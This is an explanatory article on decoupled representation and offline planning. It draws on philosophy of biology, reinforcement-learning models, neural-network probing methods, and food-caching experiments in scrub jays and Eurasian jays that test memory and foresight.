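# Decoupled representation and offline planning in animals and in trained neural networks

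## What decoupled representation and offline planning mean

A decoupled representation is an internal state of an animal or machine that carries information about the world but doesn't depend on the current stimulus and isn't tied to any one response. Offline planning means using such states to work through a course of action before taking it, or without ever taking it. For example, a person at breakfast might work out how to reach the station when a bridge is closed. They can't see the bridge, they could use the knowledge that it is closed for many other purposes, and they haven't started the journey.

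The idea of decoupled representation comes from the philosophy of biology. Kim Sterelny developed it in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), a book on how human cognition evolved. Offline planning comes from psychology, neuroscience and reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a system can learn from reward which actions to take. The two ideas are connected because a planner has to represent things that are not yet present. Researchers now look for both in rats and jays, and in neural networks that play games or produce text.

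### From detection to decoupling

Sterelny starts with the *detection system*, about the simplest arrangement that could control behaviour, in which one cue triggers one specific response. *The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett, 2015) illustrates this with the cockroach, which runs when its hair cells register a gust of air, such as a striking toad makes. The cockroach has no representation of the toad separate from the command to run. Such a system takes few resources to build and operate, but it is easy to exploit. For example, fireflies find mates by approaching the flash pattern of their own species, and some predators mimic that pattern to lure them. Spurrett doubts whether any real animal has a detection system in the strict sense, and treats the notion as a useful idealisation.

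An animal can track something more reliably by using several cues instead of one. Cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of reed warblers, and a warbler that relied on a single feature of the egg would often be wrong. The warbler uses the egg's size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has recently been near the nest. Sterelny calls this *robust tracking*. It makes the animal much harder to fool, but *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution* (Autzen, 2017) points out that the link to behaviour is as tight as before, because all those cues feed one decision, whether to keep the egg or reject it.

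The other improvement is in output. An animal has *response breadth* when the same registered fact can lead to different behaviours. Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, repeats Sterelny's example of the vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle. Depending on what else is going on, the monkey may hide, prepare to fight or just become more alert.

On Spurrett's reading, robust tracking and response breadth together yield a *decoupled representation*, an inner state that tracks some feature of the world but, in Sterelny's words, does "not have the function of controlling particular behaviors". Sterelny regards such states as "belief-like". By contrast, an ant that meets oleic acid, a chemical that decaying corpses give off, carries the corpse out of the nest. According to *Decoupled Representation* (2005), an essay on Sterelny's book, the ant has no state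 meaning "here is a corpse" that it could hold separately from "take it away", so it has nothing from which to reason about means and ends.

Sterelny's own wording is at one point narrower than Spurrett's summary. The same essay quotes him as writing that decoupled representation "is nothing but very broad-banded response", which would make it a matter of counting behaviours. The essay's two counterexamples seem right. An animal could choose from a wide range of responses using only what it senses at that instant, and another could consult long-term memory to make a single yes-or-no choice. The definition by function survives both cases. On that definition, a broad range of responses is good evidence that a state informs behaviour instead of triggering it, but it isn't what makes the state decoupled. The definition may still be too broad. Christensen (2009) argues in *The decoupled representation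 theory of the evolution of cognition* that it includes states found throughout the multicellular animals.

In Sterelny's account, whether these capacities evolve depends on how well the cues an animal can sense match the things that matter to it. In an informationally *transparent* environment, the match is simple and reliable, and a detection system is enough. In a *translucent* one, things that matter in the same way look different and things that matter differently look alike. The environment is *hostile* when other organisms cause the confusion because they gain by it, as camouflaged prey and cuckoos do. Sterelny predicts only that selection will favour robust tracking and response breadth where the benefits of better discrimination outweigh its drawbacks and the means are available. His argument elaborates a thesis from a 1996 book by Peter Godfrey-Smith, who states it in *Naturalism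 and teleology* (2012), the first chapter of the book's online edition: "The function of cognition is to enable the agent to deal with environmental complexity." *The animal sensorimotor organization* disputes that this thesis can account by itself for the origins of animal cognition. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, contrast it with a rival, signal detection theory, on which cognition exploits the regularities of an environment through useful biases.

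Decoupling may also affect whether selection favours biased mechanisms. A cockroach loses only a little time by running from a harmless draught but loses its life by ignoring a toad, so selection can favour a mechanism that raises many false alarms. Sterelny conjectures that this pressure fades once a state serves many behaviours, because no single kind of mistake is then always the less harmful one, and that selection will favour reliability instead. Autzen's model supports the conjecture for decoupled states under suitable assumptions, but it also shows that the pressure towards false alarms depends on how often the danger occurs as well as how much harm each mistake does. He compares a mechanism that misses 5% of predators and gives false alarms 10% of the time with one that has the two rates reversed. With his payoffs, the mechanism with more false alarms does better when a predator is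 present half the time (0.953 against 0.943) but worse when one is present 1% of the time (0.950 against 0.974).

### Freedom from the stimulus and freedom from the response

Eight years before Sterelny's book, the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors classified representations differently, by what triggers them. In *Cued and Detached Representations in Animal Cognition* (1995), a *cued* representation stands for something in the present situation or was triggered by something in a recent one. A *detached* representation stands for something that is neither present nor recently signalled.

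Gärdenfors illustrates the distinction between cued and detached representations with animals. A snake strikes at a mouse by sight or by sensing heat, follows the wounded mouse by smell and finds its head by touch. Even if the mouse dies in full view, the snake follows the scent trail to it. Gärdenfors doubts that the snake represents a mouse at all. A cat does better, since it combines several senses and will wait at a hole for a mouse it can no longer perceive. But its representation is still cued, because seeing the mouse enter the hole prompted it. A chimpanzee that leaves a termite hill, breaks off a twig, strips the leaves and comes back to fish for termites goes further, because no stick was there to prompt the idea of one. Gärdenfors allows that detachment comes in degrees. A later paper by Brinck and Gärdenfors, *Representation and Self-Awareness in Intentional Agents*, adds a refinement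 that matters for experiments by counting a representation of something present as detached if it could have been active in the thing's absence.

Sterelny's distinction differs from Gärdenfors's, and each property can occur without the other. Papineau describes an animal that sees a fruit tree and sits in its shade if it is hot, or climbs it if it is hungry. The sight of the tree cues the representation, but the representation is not tied to a single response. *Structural representations*, a philosophical paper, imagines the opposite case, a control system with no senses, whose behaviour is steered by an internal simulation that keeps step with the changing surroundings. No stimulus triggers the simulation's states, but their function could still be to drive one fixed routine. A rat that carries a map of a maze and can use it to reach food, water or the exit has both properties, while the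 cockroach has neither.

So evidence that a state can guide many behaviours is not evidence that it can occur without its stimulus, or vice versa. A monkey that reacts to eagles in five different ways may be unable to think of an eagle when none is present. A recording of an animal's brain activity representing a distant place shows that the state doesn't depend on the present stimulus, but not how many behaviours can use it.

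Planning requires representations that are detached and not tied to a particular response. Gärdenfors adopts Agneta Gulz's criterion that an animal plans if it represents a goal and a starting situation and can generate a representation of a partially ordered set of actions that would lead from the start to the goal. (Some steps must precede others, while the rest can come in any order.) He says the representations of the goal and the actions must be detached, or the animal has no choice. They must also be free from a particular response, because if representing the left-hand path made an animal go left, it could never compare that path with the right-hand one. Planning is safer than acting on every idea because the animal can try out bad ideas without suffering the consequences, provided that its inner model is accurate. Gärdenfors gives the example of a monkey that soon dies because it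 imagines a branch where there is none.

Gärdenfors then distinguishes two kinds of planning. *Immediate planning* serves a present need, as when the chimpanzee makes its tool because it wants termites now. *Anticipatory planning* serves a need that the animal does not yet have, as when people build a shelter in summer because winter will be cold. This second kind requires a detached representation of the future need as well as of the means. Storing food is not enough to show anticipatory planning. A squirrel that gathers nuts in autumn will carry on even if someone fills its store, and Gärdenfors concludes that it follows an instinctive routine and has no representation of winter. On the evidence available in 1995, he also held that only humans plan for future needs, a claim that experimenters have since tested.

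### Four ways to use experience

Behaviour that looks planned may come from something cheaper. Reinforcement learning gives exact descriptions of the alternatives, and Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, lay them side by side. All of them start from a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state. The *value* of a state is the total reward that a system can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

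$$V(s) = E\left[R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \dots\right]$$

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how steeply rewards are discounted the later they arrive. The methods differ in what they store and how much they compute when choosing an action.

The cheapest is to store the value itself. A *cached value* is a stored estimate of how good an action or a state is, ready for use without any fresh look at its consequences. After each step from state *s* to state *s′* the system compares what it expected with what it got, and moves the estimate part of the way:

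$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[R + \gamma V(s') - V(s)]$$

The term in brackets is the prediction error, and α is the learning rate. This is a typical case of *model-free reinforcement learning*, which trains a system by reward without giving it an explicit model of its environment or a search procedure. A cached value records that going left has been good, but not what lies to the left.

The most demanding of these representations is the *transition model*, which gives the next state for each state and action, or the probability of each possible next state. A system can combine it with the rewards to calculate values afresh by following chains of consequences. People often call this a world model, but they also use that phrase for something weaker, an internal representation of the current state, such as the positions of the pieces on a chessboard. A system can represent the current state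 without having a transition model.

Between the two lies the *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced. For each state it stores how often the system can expect to visit every other state from there on, again with discounting. Write *M(s, s′)* for that expected count and *w(s′)* for the reward in *s′*, and the value follows from one multiplication and a sum:

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,w(s')$$

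This is nearly as fast as reading off a cached value, but it takes more storage, since a task with 100 states needs a table of 10,000 entries. The table also depends on the system's habits, because it predicts where the system will end up if it keeps behaving as it did while learning.

The fourth method concerns when planning happens. Offline planning means evaluating sequences of actions over states that the system neither perceives nor acts on at the time. *Decision-time planning* happens when a choice is due and selects the next action. *Background planning* happens between choices, during rest, sleep or pauses in a task, and changes the system's later behavior. The classic scheme for background planning is Dyna, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton published in 1991. Dyna keeps cached values and, between real steps, updates them using imagined steps in the same way it does using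 real ones. It draws the imagined steps from a learned transition model or replays them from memory.

The word "offline" has more than one meaning. Many neuroscientists use "offline planning" only for background planning. "Offline reinforcement learning" means learning from a fixed dataset collected in advance, with no chance to try new actions, and a system trained this way may or may not plan.

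### An example with two rooms

Suppose an animal stands at a junction. Left leads through room A to food worth 10, and right leads through room B to water worth 6. It has made both trips many times and prefers left. We ignore discounting to keep the arithmetic simple.

In Test 1, the experimenter feeds the animal until food is worth 0 to it, then returns it to the junction. It should now go right. In Test 2, the animal starts again from its original state, hungry and fully trained. The experimenter places it directly in each room, where it finds that A now leads to water and B to food, then returns it to the junction. It should again go right, because the food has moved. In both tests, the animal has to choose before it has made the trip from the junction under the new conditions.

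| What the animal relies on | Test 1: left / right | Test 2: left / right |
|---|---|---|
| True worth | 0 / 6 | 6 / 10 |
| Cached values | 10 / 6, goes left | 10 / 6, goes left |
| Successor representation | 0 / 6, goes right | 10 / 6, goes left |
| Planning with a transition model | 0 / 6, goes right | 6 / 10, goes right |

Cached values fail both tests because the values stored for the junction can change only when the animal sets out from the junction. The successor representation stores that left leads to A and then food, and right to B and then water. In Test 1 it multiplies the predicted visit to food by food's new value of 0 and gets the right answer. In Test 2 the animal's time in the rooms corrects the entries for the rooms, but the entry for "left at the junction" still predicts food. The planner stores single steps and can combine "left leads to A" with "A leads to water", even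 though it has never experienced them in sequence.

The example assumes that the first two systems store their numbers for the actions at the junction and do not look ahead. A system that stored which rooms lay to the left and right could pass Test 2 by looking one step ahead and using their corrected values. It would fail if the corridor between the junction and the rooms were too long for one step to reach them.

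Russek and colleagues applied the same logic to simulated mazes. A successor representation found the shortest path to a newly placed reward on the first trial, but walked up to a new barrier instead of taking the detour. A full planner handled both changes. They stress that a system that fails such a test cannot pass it under any parameter setting. Psychologists have also tested people on both kinds of change. In the design that *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes, participants learn two sequences of three stimuli, each with a reward at the end. They then see the sequences from the middle stimulus onwards, with either the rewards or the final stimuli swapped, and say which starting stimulus they prefer. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, people have the difficulty with changed transitions that a successor representation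 would produce.

Even Test 2 does not prove that the animal planned at the junction, because earlier replay can correct the cached values. After visiting the rooms, the animal values A at 6 and B at 10. Suppose it then rests and replays the old step from the junction to A, with a learning rate of one half. The prediction error is 6 − 10 = −4, so the value of left falls from 10 to 8. Replaying the step to B raises the value of right from 6 to 8. A second round changes the values to 7 for left and 9 for right. When the animal returns to the junction, it will go right after only comparing these two stored values.

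In Test 1, replay also has to use food's current value, because replaying the trip to food with its old reward of 10 would change nothing. Working backwards, the first round of replay lowers A from 10 to 5 and left from 10 to 7.5. The second lowers them to 2.5 and 5, which makes right, at 6, the better choice. Russek and colleagues point out that an animal still relies on its stale values when it has too little time for replay or is in a truly new situation.

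There is some evidence that people do this. In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Otto and colleagues, 2018), 24 volunteers played a thief who chooses between two parts of a building and then between two places to look for money. After learning the layout, they revisited only the second stage, where the amounts changed in some rounds. They later chose again from the entrance, without feedback. Brain scans during the rest periods showed traces of the states from the task, and stronger traces predicted that the person would switch to the better route. Larger surprises predicted more replay, which fits a rule from computer science for deciding which memories to replay first. The experimenters measured replay but did not control it, so the result is a correlation. Since the rewards changed while the layout stayed the same, as in Test 1, a successor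 representation could in principle have produced the same choices.

### Looking inside brains and networks

Behaviour can often be explained in several ways, so researchers also record internal activity. In animals, many of these recordings come from *place cells*, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire mainly when the animal is in one place. Once researchers know which cell goes with which place, they can infer a location from the firing, even when the animal is somewhere else. In this setting, *replay* is the rapid reactivation of a sequence of place cells while the animal is not travelling that route.

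An *activation* in an artificial neural network is the counterpart of a neuron's firing. The network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, and its activations are the numbers it computes along the way. They change with every input, whereas the network's weights are set during training and stay fixed during use.

*Transformers* are the networks behind most language models, and researchers have also trained them on board games. A transformer handles a sequence of items, such as pieces of words or the squares of a board, and keeps a separate list of activations for each. At every layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between positions, so researchers can test at which position and at which layer a given piece of information appears.

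To find such a representation, researchers use a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a chosen property from the network's activations, such as whether a certain square is occupied. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the activations contain that information in a readable form. This does not show that the network uses the information, and a probe with enough capacity may be computing the property itself.

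An *intervention* directly tests whether a system uses a representation. The researcher changes an internal state and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted. For example, if certain activations mean "this square is empty", then altering them to mean "occupied" should alter the moves that depend on that square. Because any crude enough alteration will disrupt a system, a convincing intervention produces the specific change in behaviour that the hypothesis predicts, while a control alteration of similar size does not.

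### Three questions to ask of any result

Representing the future requires an inner state that stands for an action or situation still to come. A cached value doesn't qualify, because it represents only how good an option is, not what will happen. Researchers usually test for such a state by decoding place-cell activity in animals or probing activations in neural networks. Both methods need a control for the possibility that the future action or situation can be predicted from the present situation alone.

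A system that represents the future may have computed it or retrieved it from memory. A successor representation, for example, represents future states using a stored summary of past trips. Test 2 is a model for distinguishing computation from retrieval, because the right answer depends on combining facts that the system has never encountered together. Passing the test doesn't show whether the system combined them when it made the choice or during the rest beforehand. Look-ahead, in which a system represents a future move and this influences its present one, isn't enough to show computation, because the system could have memorised the future move along with the position.

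A representation can predict an animal's choice without guiding it. For example, a rat's place cells might fire in the order of the places along the left-hand route while a habit stored elsewhere in the brain determines which way the rat turns. The sequence would still predict the turn if the habit also influenced the place cells. Testing whether the sequence guides the choice requires changing the sequence and seeing whether the rat goes a different way.

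## Food-caching experiments with jays

Jays and other members of the crow family hide food and return for it hours, days or months later, a habit biologists call *caching*. Experimenters can use caching to test memory, because a returning jay can't see what is in the cache, and planning, because a jay making a cache is handling food it will eat later. *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023) reports that in the wild, nutcrackers and jays very probably recover what they hide (estimates run from 50 to 99%) and rely on visual cues, not smell.

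Caching alone is weak evidence of foresight in jays, as nut-gathering is in squirrels. Thom and Clayton (2014) point out in *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays* that scrub jays keep caching even without any feedback from recovery. Experimenters therefore look at which food the jays hide, where they hide it, and which caches they dig up.

### Worms that rot and peanuts that keep

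In *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays*, Clayton and Dickinson (1998) gave jays peanuts and wax worms. Jays prefer the worms, but worms rot. In each trial, a jay hid one food in one side of a sand-filled tray, hid the other food in the other side 120 hours later, and got the tray back 4 hours after that. Worms hidden second had been buried for 4 hours at recovery and were still good, while worms hidden first had been buried for 124 hours, and birds in the Degrade group found them rotten. For the Replenish group, the experimenters put in fresh worms before recovery, so those birds had no chance to learn that worms rot.

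Before the test, the experimenters removed all the food so that smell couldn't guide the search. Birds in the Degrade group searched the worm side when the worms would have been 4 hours old and the peanut side when they would have been 124 hours old. Birds that had never encountered a rotten worm didn't switch to the peanut side. In both kinds of trial, the jay had last hidden food 4 hours earlier and faced the same sort of tray, so it couldn't work out where to dig from what it saw. It must have kept a record of which food was on which side and which had been there longer.

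A later experiment from the same research programme makes a stronger case, because the jays had to use something they learned after hiding the food. As Brea and colleagues describe it, the birds hid peanuts in one half of a tray and crickets in the other on each of three days, with a new tray each day. In their experience up to then, crickets stayed fresh for three days. They recovered food from the first tray on day four and from the second on day five, and both times the peanuts were good but the crickets had decayed. On day six they got the third tray and searched less for crickets than for peanuts. They had never recovered food from that tray, so they can't have learned from it that its crickets were bad. They must have combined their memory of what they hid there with what they had since learned about crickets decaying. Test 1 in the two-room example uses the same logic, because the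 outcome stays the same while its value changes.

### Why "episodic-like"

Psychologists use the term *episodic memory* for the conscious recollection of events in one's own past, and contrast it with knowing facts. The evidence for it in people comes mostly from what they say about their memories. Jays can't report theirs, so Clayton and Dickinson used the term *episodic-like memory* for the behaviour they had found, whether or not the birds consciously remember. Davies and Clayton (2024), in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, list three criteria for it. The animal must recall what happened, where and when (content), hold these together as one representation (structure), and store them in a way that doesn't fix how it will later use them (flexibility). The flexibility criterion is very close to Sterelny's definition of a decoupled representation, and the cricket experiment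 is the best evidence that jays meet this criterion.

Many psychologists doubt that knowing what was hidden, where and when amounts to episodic memory. Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, observes that he knows what was signed in Philadelphia on 4 July 1776 but doesn't remember the signing. A jay might likewise keep a running record in which the worms on the left now count as spoiled, and never think back to the moment when it hid them. This possibility makes it hard to tell whether jays relive the past, but it matters much less for decoupling, because a running record of hidden food can still inform more than one response.

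It is harder to say whether the record is also detached in Gärdenfors's sense, because the tray is in front of the jay when it searches and may cue the memory.

A related worry is that the jays, after many rounds of training, may expect a memory test and could therefore keep in mind the facts they will need. Davies, Garcia-Pelegrin and Clayton (2024), in *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory*, tried to avoid this by testing for a detail that the birds had no reason to remember. Seven Eurasian jays first learned to watch an experimenter put a mealworm under one of four identical cups and then choose that cup, which required remembering only its position. Later the cups had different markings, such as a coloured shape on the front. A jay watched the experimenter put five mealworms under one cup, then spent ten minutes outside while the experimenter removed the worms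 and set the cups out elsewhere in a random order. When the jay returned, it could choose the right cup only by remembering the marking.

The jays chose the right cup significantly more often than the 25% expected by chance. In a control task, the experimenter rearranged the cups out of sight straight after hiding the food, and the birds kept choosing by position, which suggests that they didn't habitually use the markings. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that the jays could have attended to the markings, since each test followed at least five practice trials with the same cups. If the markings were irrelevant to the birds at first, the result is also relevant to decoupling, because the jays stored a fact before they had a use for it.

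### Has the memory simply faded?

Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis, psychologists who regard mental time travel as uniquely human, suggested a simpler explanation for the switch from worms to peanuts. Jays like worms better, so they may form a stronger memory of where the worms are, but that memory may fade after a long delay. In a tray with only two sides, a bird that has stopped searching one side will seem to prefer the other.

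Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025), in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, re-examined the question with four trays. The jays hid worms in one tray and pine nuts in another. They could see the other two trays but couldn't use them until recovery. If their memory of the worms had faded, the jays should spread their searches across all four trays, but if they remembered the worms and knew they had rotted, they should search the tray with the nuts.

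Only four of the eleven birds completed both the 4-hour and the 76-hour test. After the short delay, all four went to the worm tray first. After the long delay, one went first to the nuts, one to the worms and two to trays that had never held food, which is no better than chance. Four more birds completed only the 76-hour test, and three of the eight birds tested at that delay went to the nuts first. Over the full 20 minutes, the birds on average searched the worm tray most after the short delay and the nut tray most after the long one, but this switch was far from statistically significant (p = 0.272).

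Worsfold and colleagues also separated two movements that earlier studies had counted together, a direct poke of the beak into one spot and a broad sideways swipe. For pokes alone, the interaction between tray and delay was significant (p = 0.008), because the birds poked more in the worm tray after the short delay. They conclude that the results support the earlier findings, and they present the separation of pokes from swipes as a method for others to use. The separation looks useful, but the poke result comes from one of many tests on four birds, using data collected in 2013 and 2014. It also concerns the short delay, while Suddendorf and Corballis's interpretation concerns the long one. After the long delay, the birds' first searches fit a faded memory at least as well as knowledge that the worms had rotted.

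Older experiments in which food improved with age provide better evidence against the fading account. *Why might animals remember?*, a review of episodic memory research in animals, reports that scrub jays can learn to search for wax worms after a long interval and not after a short one. A memory that only weakened with time couldn't produce that pattern.

### Breakfast tomorrow

A jay can remember a cache without having foreseen anything when it made it, so none of this shows planning. Experimenters set out to test the *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis*, which says that only humans can act to meet a need they don't have at the time. It puts the limit on other animals' planning where Gärdenfors put it in 1995, between immediate and anticipatory planning. To test it, an experimenter has to give an animal a predictable future need that differs from its present one, then see which need its choices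 serve. If a hungry jay stores food, that isn't evidence against the hypothesis, because the jay may be acting on its present hunger.

Raby and colleagues published the best-known test in 2007. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes the design of that test. On six consecutive days, the experimenters confined each scrub jay to one of two compartments. For the first two hours of the morning, one compartment always had food and the other never did. The birds could eat freely for the rest of the day. On the sixth evening they had their only chance to hide food in both compartments, and they hid more in the one that had no food in the mornings. In a second experiment, one compartment offered peanuts in the morning and the other offered kibble, a dry pet food. The jays hid more of each food in the compartment that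 had lacked it.

The design is strong because the jays had only one caching session. No jay had ever hidden food in these compartments and benefited from finding it there, so reward can't have taught them to hide food there. A jay that planned would have had to combine two things it had never experienced in sequence: that it might wake up in the bare compartment, and that food hidden there in the evening would still be there in the morning.

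But a jay could make the same choices without representing the next morning. Sara Shettleworth, who studies animal cognition, suggested that jays tend to hide a food in places where they haven't encountered it before. This would spread their supplies evenly and protect them against thieves that raid one type of food. Amodio and colleagues call this the *compensatory caching hypothesis*. They cite some support from field observers, who never saw wild American crows hide walnuts near the tree they came from and found that the crows carried them up to two kilometres before caching them. Brea and colleagues propose a different mechanism, in which being hungry for a food in a place gradually strengthens the tendency to hide that food there. In both explanations, the jay responds only to what has happened in each compartment.

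### A test that sets the explanations against each other

In Raby's experiments, a planner and a compensating bird should do the same thing, because the compartment that had lacked food in the past was also the one that would lack it next. Amodio and colleagues separated past from future by making the food alternate. Eurasian jays visited three compartments in rotation over nine days, while the food on offer switched daily between powdered peanuts and powdered macadamia nuts. (They couldn't cache powder.) Each compartment therefore had a majority food, which the bird had met there twice, and a different food due on the next visit. This is the schedule for a jay that began with peanuts:

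| Compartment | Food on its three visits | Food due next | A planner should hide | A compensating bird should hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1, 4, 7 | peanut, macadamia, peanut | macadamia | peanuts | macadamias |
| Days 2, 5, 8 | macadamia, peanut, macadamia | peanut | macadamias | peanuts |
| Days 3, 6, 9 | peanut, macadamia, peanut | macadamia | peanuts | macadamias |

On the ninth day, about three hours after the last visit, each bird could hide whole nuts of both kinds in all three compartments. A bird that planned only one day ahead would hide peanuts in the day-10 compartment and ignore the other two.

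The six jays that reached the test showed neither planning nor compensation. Amodio and colleagues compared 13 statistical models of where the birds hid the nuts. In the best model, each bird had its own favourite food to hide and the compartment made no difference. This model had a probability of 0.997 given the data, compared with 0.0014 for planning and 0.00001 for compensation. They then simplified the task so that the jays found either food or an empty bowl, preregistered their predictions and repeated the experiment with six birds. The model with an even spread across compartments again did best, with a probability of 0.72, compared with 0.16 for compensation and 0.002 for planning.

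These figures are less decisive than they look. In the first experiment, one of the six birds hid nothing, another hid a single item, and each bird was tested only once. The task was also much harder than Raby's, because to plan, a bird had to track a three-day cycle and a two-day cycle at once from nine 15-minute visits, then project both forward. Amodio and colleagues add that food in the wild is unlikely to come and go on such a schedule. A jay could fail this task and still be able to foresee a breakfast that never varies. So the study doesn't overturn Raby's finding, but it also doesn't give it the support that clear evidence of planning would have.

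A more direct attempt to repeat the breakfast experiments, in Canada jays, also failed. Brea and colleagues suggest that its six birds may have been too few. They simulated the published caching experiments using jays that learn by a simple rule. With the original numbers of birds, the simulations matched the original level of significance on the main statistical tests only about half the time, compared with 85 to 90% of the time with ten times as many birds. If that is roughly right, a null result from six jays is very weak evidence against the original findings. There is also reason for caution about the positive results, because when small studies often miss real effects, a larger share of their significant findings will be flukes.

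### Storing food that the bird doesn't want

Researchers still disputed how far Raby's jays had acted independently of what they wanted that evening. In the same year, Correia and colleagues investigated this using *specific satiety*, in which an animal that has just eaten its fill of one food loses interest in it but still wants others. As Thom and Clayton summarise the procedure, the experimenters fed scrub jays one food, such as peanuts, let them hide both peanuts and kibble, and then fed them the other food before they recovered their caches. A jay full of peanuts wants kibble when it hides the food, but it will want peanuts when it recovers its caches because it will then be full of kibble.

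In the first trial, the jays followed their present appetite and stored less of the food they had just eaten. In the second and third trials, they switched to storing the food they would want at recovery. If they did this because they foresaw what they would want, the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis is false.

According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Suddendorf and Corballis objected that the birds did not prefer to store the food that would become more desirable. Correia's design compared different groups of birds, and groups can differ in their caching even if neither favours the food it will want later. Another objection is that even if the switch was real, a good memory could explain it without foresight. At the first recovery, a jay that now wants peanuts finds one, remembers having hidden it, and becomes more inclined to hide peanuts next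 time. Amodio and colleagues call this the *mnemonic association hypothesis*.

The timing of the switch is consistent with both foresight and association. Even a jay that planned ahead couldn't have known in the first trial that it would be fed kibble before recovering its food, so it couldn't have changed what it hid until the second trial.

Cheke and Clayton (2011), in *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) overcome their current desires*, answered some of the criticism by comparing each bird's caching for two different future desires, both of which conflicted with its present desire. They report that the jays cached appropriately for each, which a bird that had merely come to favour one food couldn't have done. But these jays also hid and recovered food over several rounds, and Amodio and colleagues note that the birds could have repeated whatever had worked in the first.

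If jays foresee recovering their food, the expected delay might affect how they cache it, because worms rot and other birds steal them. Thom and Clayton found no such effect. Eight scrub jays distributed mealworms evenly among trays that came back after 1, 25 or 49 hours. In a second experiment, jays given 20 wax worms and a single tray hid about five worms whether the tray came back after 7 minutes or 26 hours. The birds may have been indifferent to the delay, or they may never have learned which delay to expect. Either way, the experiments give no evidence that a jay hiding a worm represents when it will eat it.

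### Jays that learn without planning

The mnemonic association hypothesis explains Correia's results but not Raby's, because Raby's birds had no earlier recovery to learn from. Compensatory caching explains Raby's results but leaves others unexplained. Someone who rejects planning therefore seems to need a separate explanation for each experiment. Brea and colleagues built a single model that covers all of them and compared it with 1,568 data points from 28 published experiments.

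Their simulated jay has three parts. The first is a set of hunger variables, one for each food. Eating a food lowers its variable, which makes the bird less likely to eat or hide more of it. The second is a memory that links each tray to the food hidden in it. The link shifts over successive nights from one layer of simulated neurons to the next, so the layer that responds when the bird sees the tray again shows how old the cache is. The third is a set of caching weights, which determine how strongly the bird tends to hide a given food in a given tray. These weights are cached values in the sense explained earlier, and experience changes them directly.

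An experiment by de Kort and colleagues shows how the weights work. Jays hid worms in tray A while a cover kept them out of tray B. A day later, half of the birds found that their worms had vanished from A and turned up in B. After two such rounds these birds preferred to hide worms in B, while the others stayed with A. This is what one would expect from a planner that foresees theft. In the model, the sight of tray A at recovery revives the memory of the worm, which reactivates the same neurons that were active when the bird hid it. The bird then finds the worm or fails to, and the outcome changes the connection between those neurons. In outline, such a rule has the form

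$$\Delta w_{fx} \propto r\,\phi_f\,\phi_x$$

where *w* is the weight for hiding food *f* in tray *x*, the two φ terms are the activity of the neurons for the food and the tray, and *r* is positive for a good outcome and negative for a bad one. The memory bridges the day between the decision and its result, so the bird ends up with a lower weight for tray A and no expectation about what will happen there. The weights also rise slowly, in places where the bird can cache, for any food that it is hungry for. That second rule accounts for Raby's results.

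Brea and colleagues compared this model with a simulated planner. Before hiding food, the planner searches a stored record of past events for moments like the present one, plays the record forward to the next recovery and takes the outcome into account. It fitted the data no better than the simpler model. Holding the caching weights constant made the fit worse only for the planning experiments. Removing the memory as well made it worse for the memory experiments. Appetite and fixed habits alone therefore can't explain the data, but offline planning isn't needed to explain them.

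This conclusion is limited because the model fits well only with separate settings for each experiment. With the same settings for all 28, it failed to capture the variation in results, which Brea and colleagues attribute to the season or other unrecorded differences. A model this flexible shows that simple learning could have produced the results, but doesn't establish that it did. The planner was also only one of many possible planners.

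Brea and colleagues describe their simulated birds as stimulus-response machines with added memory, but the birds differ greatly from Spurrett's cockroach. A bird's memory of a worm, together with its hunger and what it has since learned about old worms, affects whether it searches a tray. The memory also affects what the bird hides there in future. On Sterelny's definition, this is at least a modest case of decoupled representation, though the birds never evaluate a sequence of actions. Decoupled memory can therefore exist without offline planning, and good evidence that jays have such memory shouldn't count as evidence that they plan offline.

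Researchers have had much the same argument about tools. The psychologist Endel Tulving proposed the spoon test, which requires an individual to draw on a past episode and prepare now for a need that will arise somewhere else (Pendleton and Clayton, 2026, *Time in mind*). Kabadayi and Osvath reported in 2017 that ravens pass tests of this kind. The birds picked out a tool for an absent puzzle box, or a token that they could later exchange for food, and kept it until they could use it. Johan Lind replied in 2018 with a simulation of associative learning. In training, the tool and the token had repeatedly led to food, so they had become valuable to the birds in their own right, and a raven could prefer them to unfamiliar objects without thinking of the box. Brea and colleagues accept that model-free learning can explain such experiments in crows and apes. The objection depends on the birds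 having been rewarded for using the same object before, so it would have less force against a bird that chose a new object because its shape suited the task ahead.

### What choices can settle

The jay experiments have ruled out several explanations of how the birds search for cached food, because each predicts choices the birds didn't make. A fixed preference for worms can't explain why the jays' search changes with the worms' age, fading memory can't explain searching that increases as the food ages, and a value attached to each tray can't explain the jays' response to crickets in a tray they had never reopened. The remaining explanation is that the jays keep some record of what food is where and how long it has been there, which they can combine with later information. Their behaviour doesn't reveal the form of that record or whether they experience anything when they use it.

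The published experiments haven't excluded explanations other than planning, because in those with positive results, the jay's past experience already favoured the choice that would serve its future needs. A sharper test would use two compartments that lack breakfast equally often, and a coloured light each evening to indicate which one the jay will wake up in. After learning what the lights mean, the jay would get a single chance to hide food. Compensation and past hunger would give it no reason to prefer either compartment, and it would have no earlier recovery of hidden food to learn from. A jay that plans should hide its food in the compartment the light indicates.

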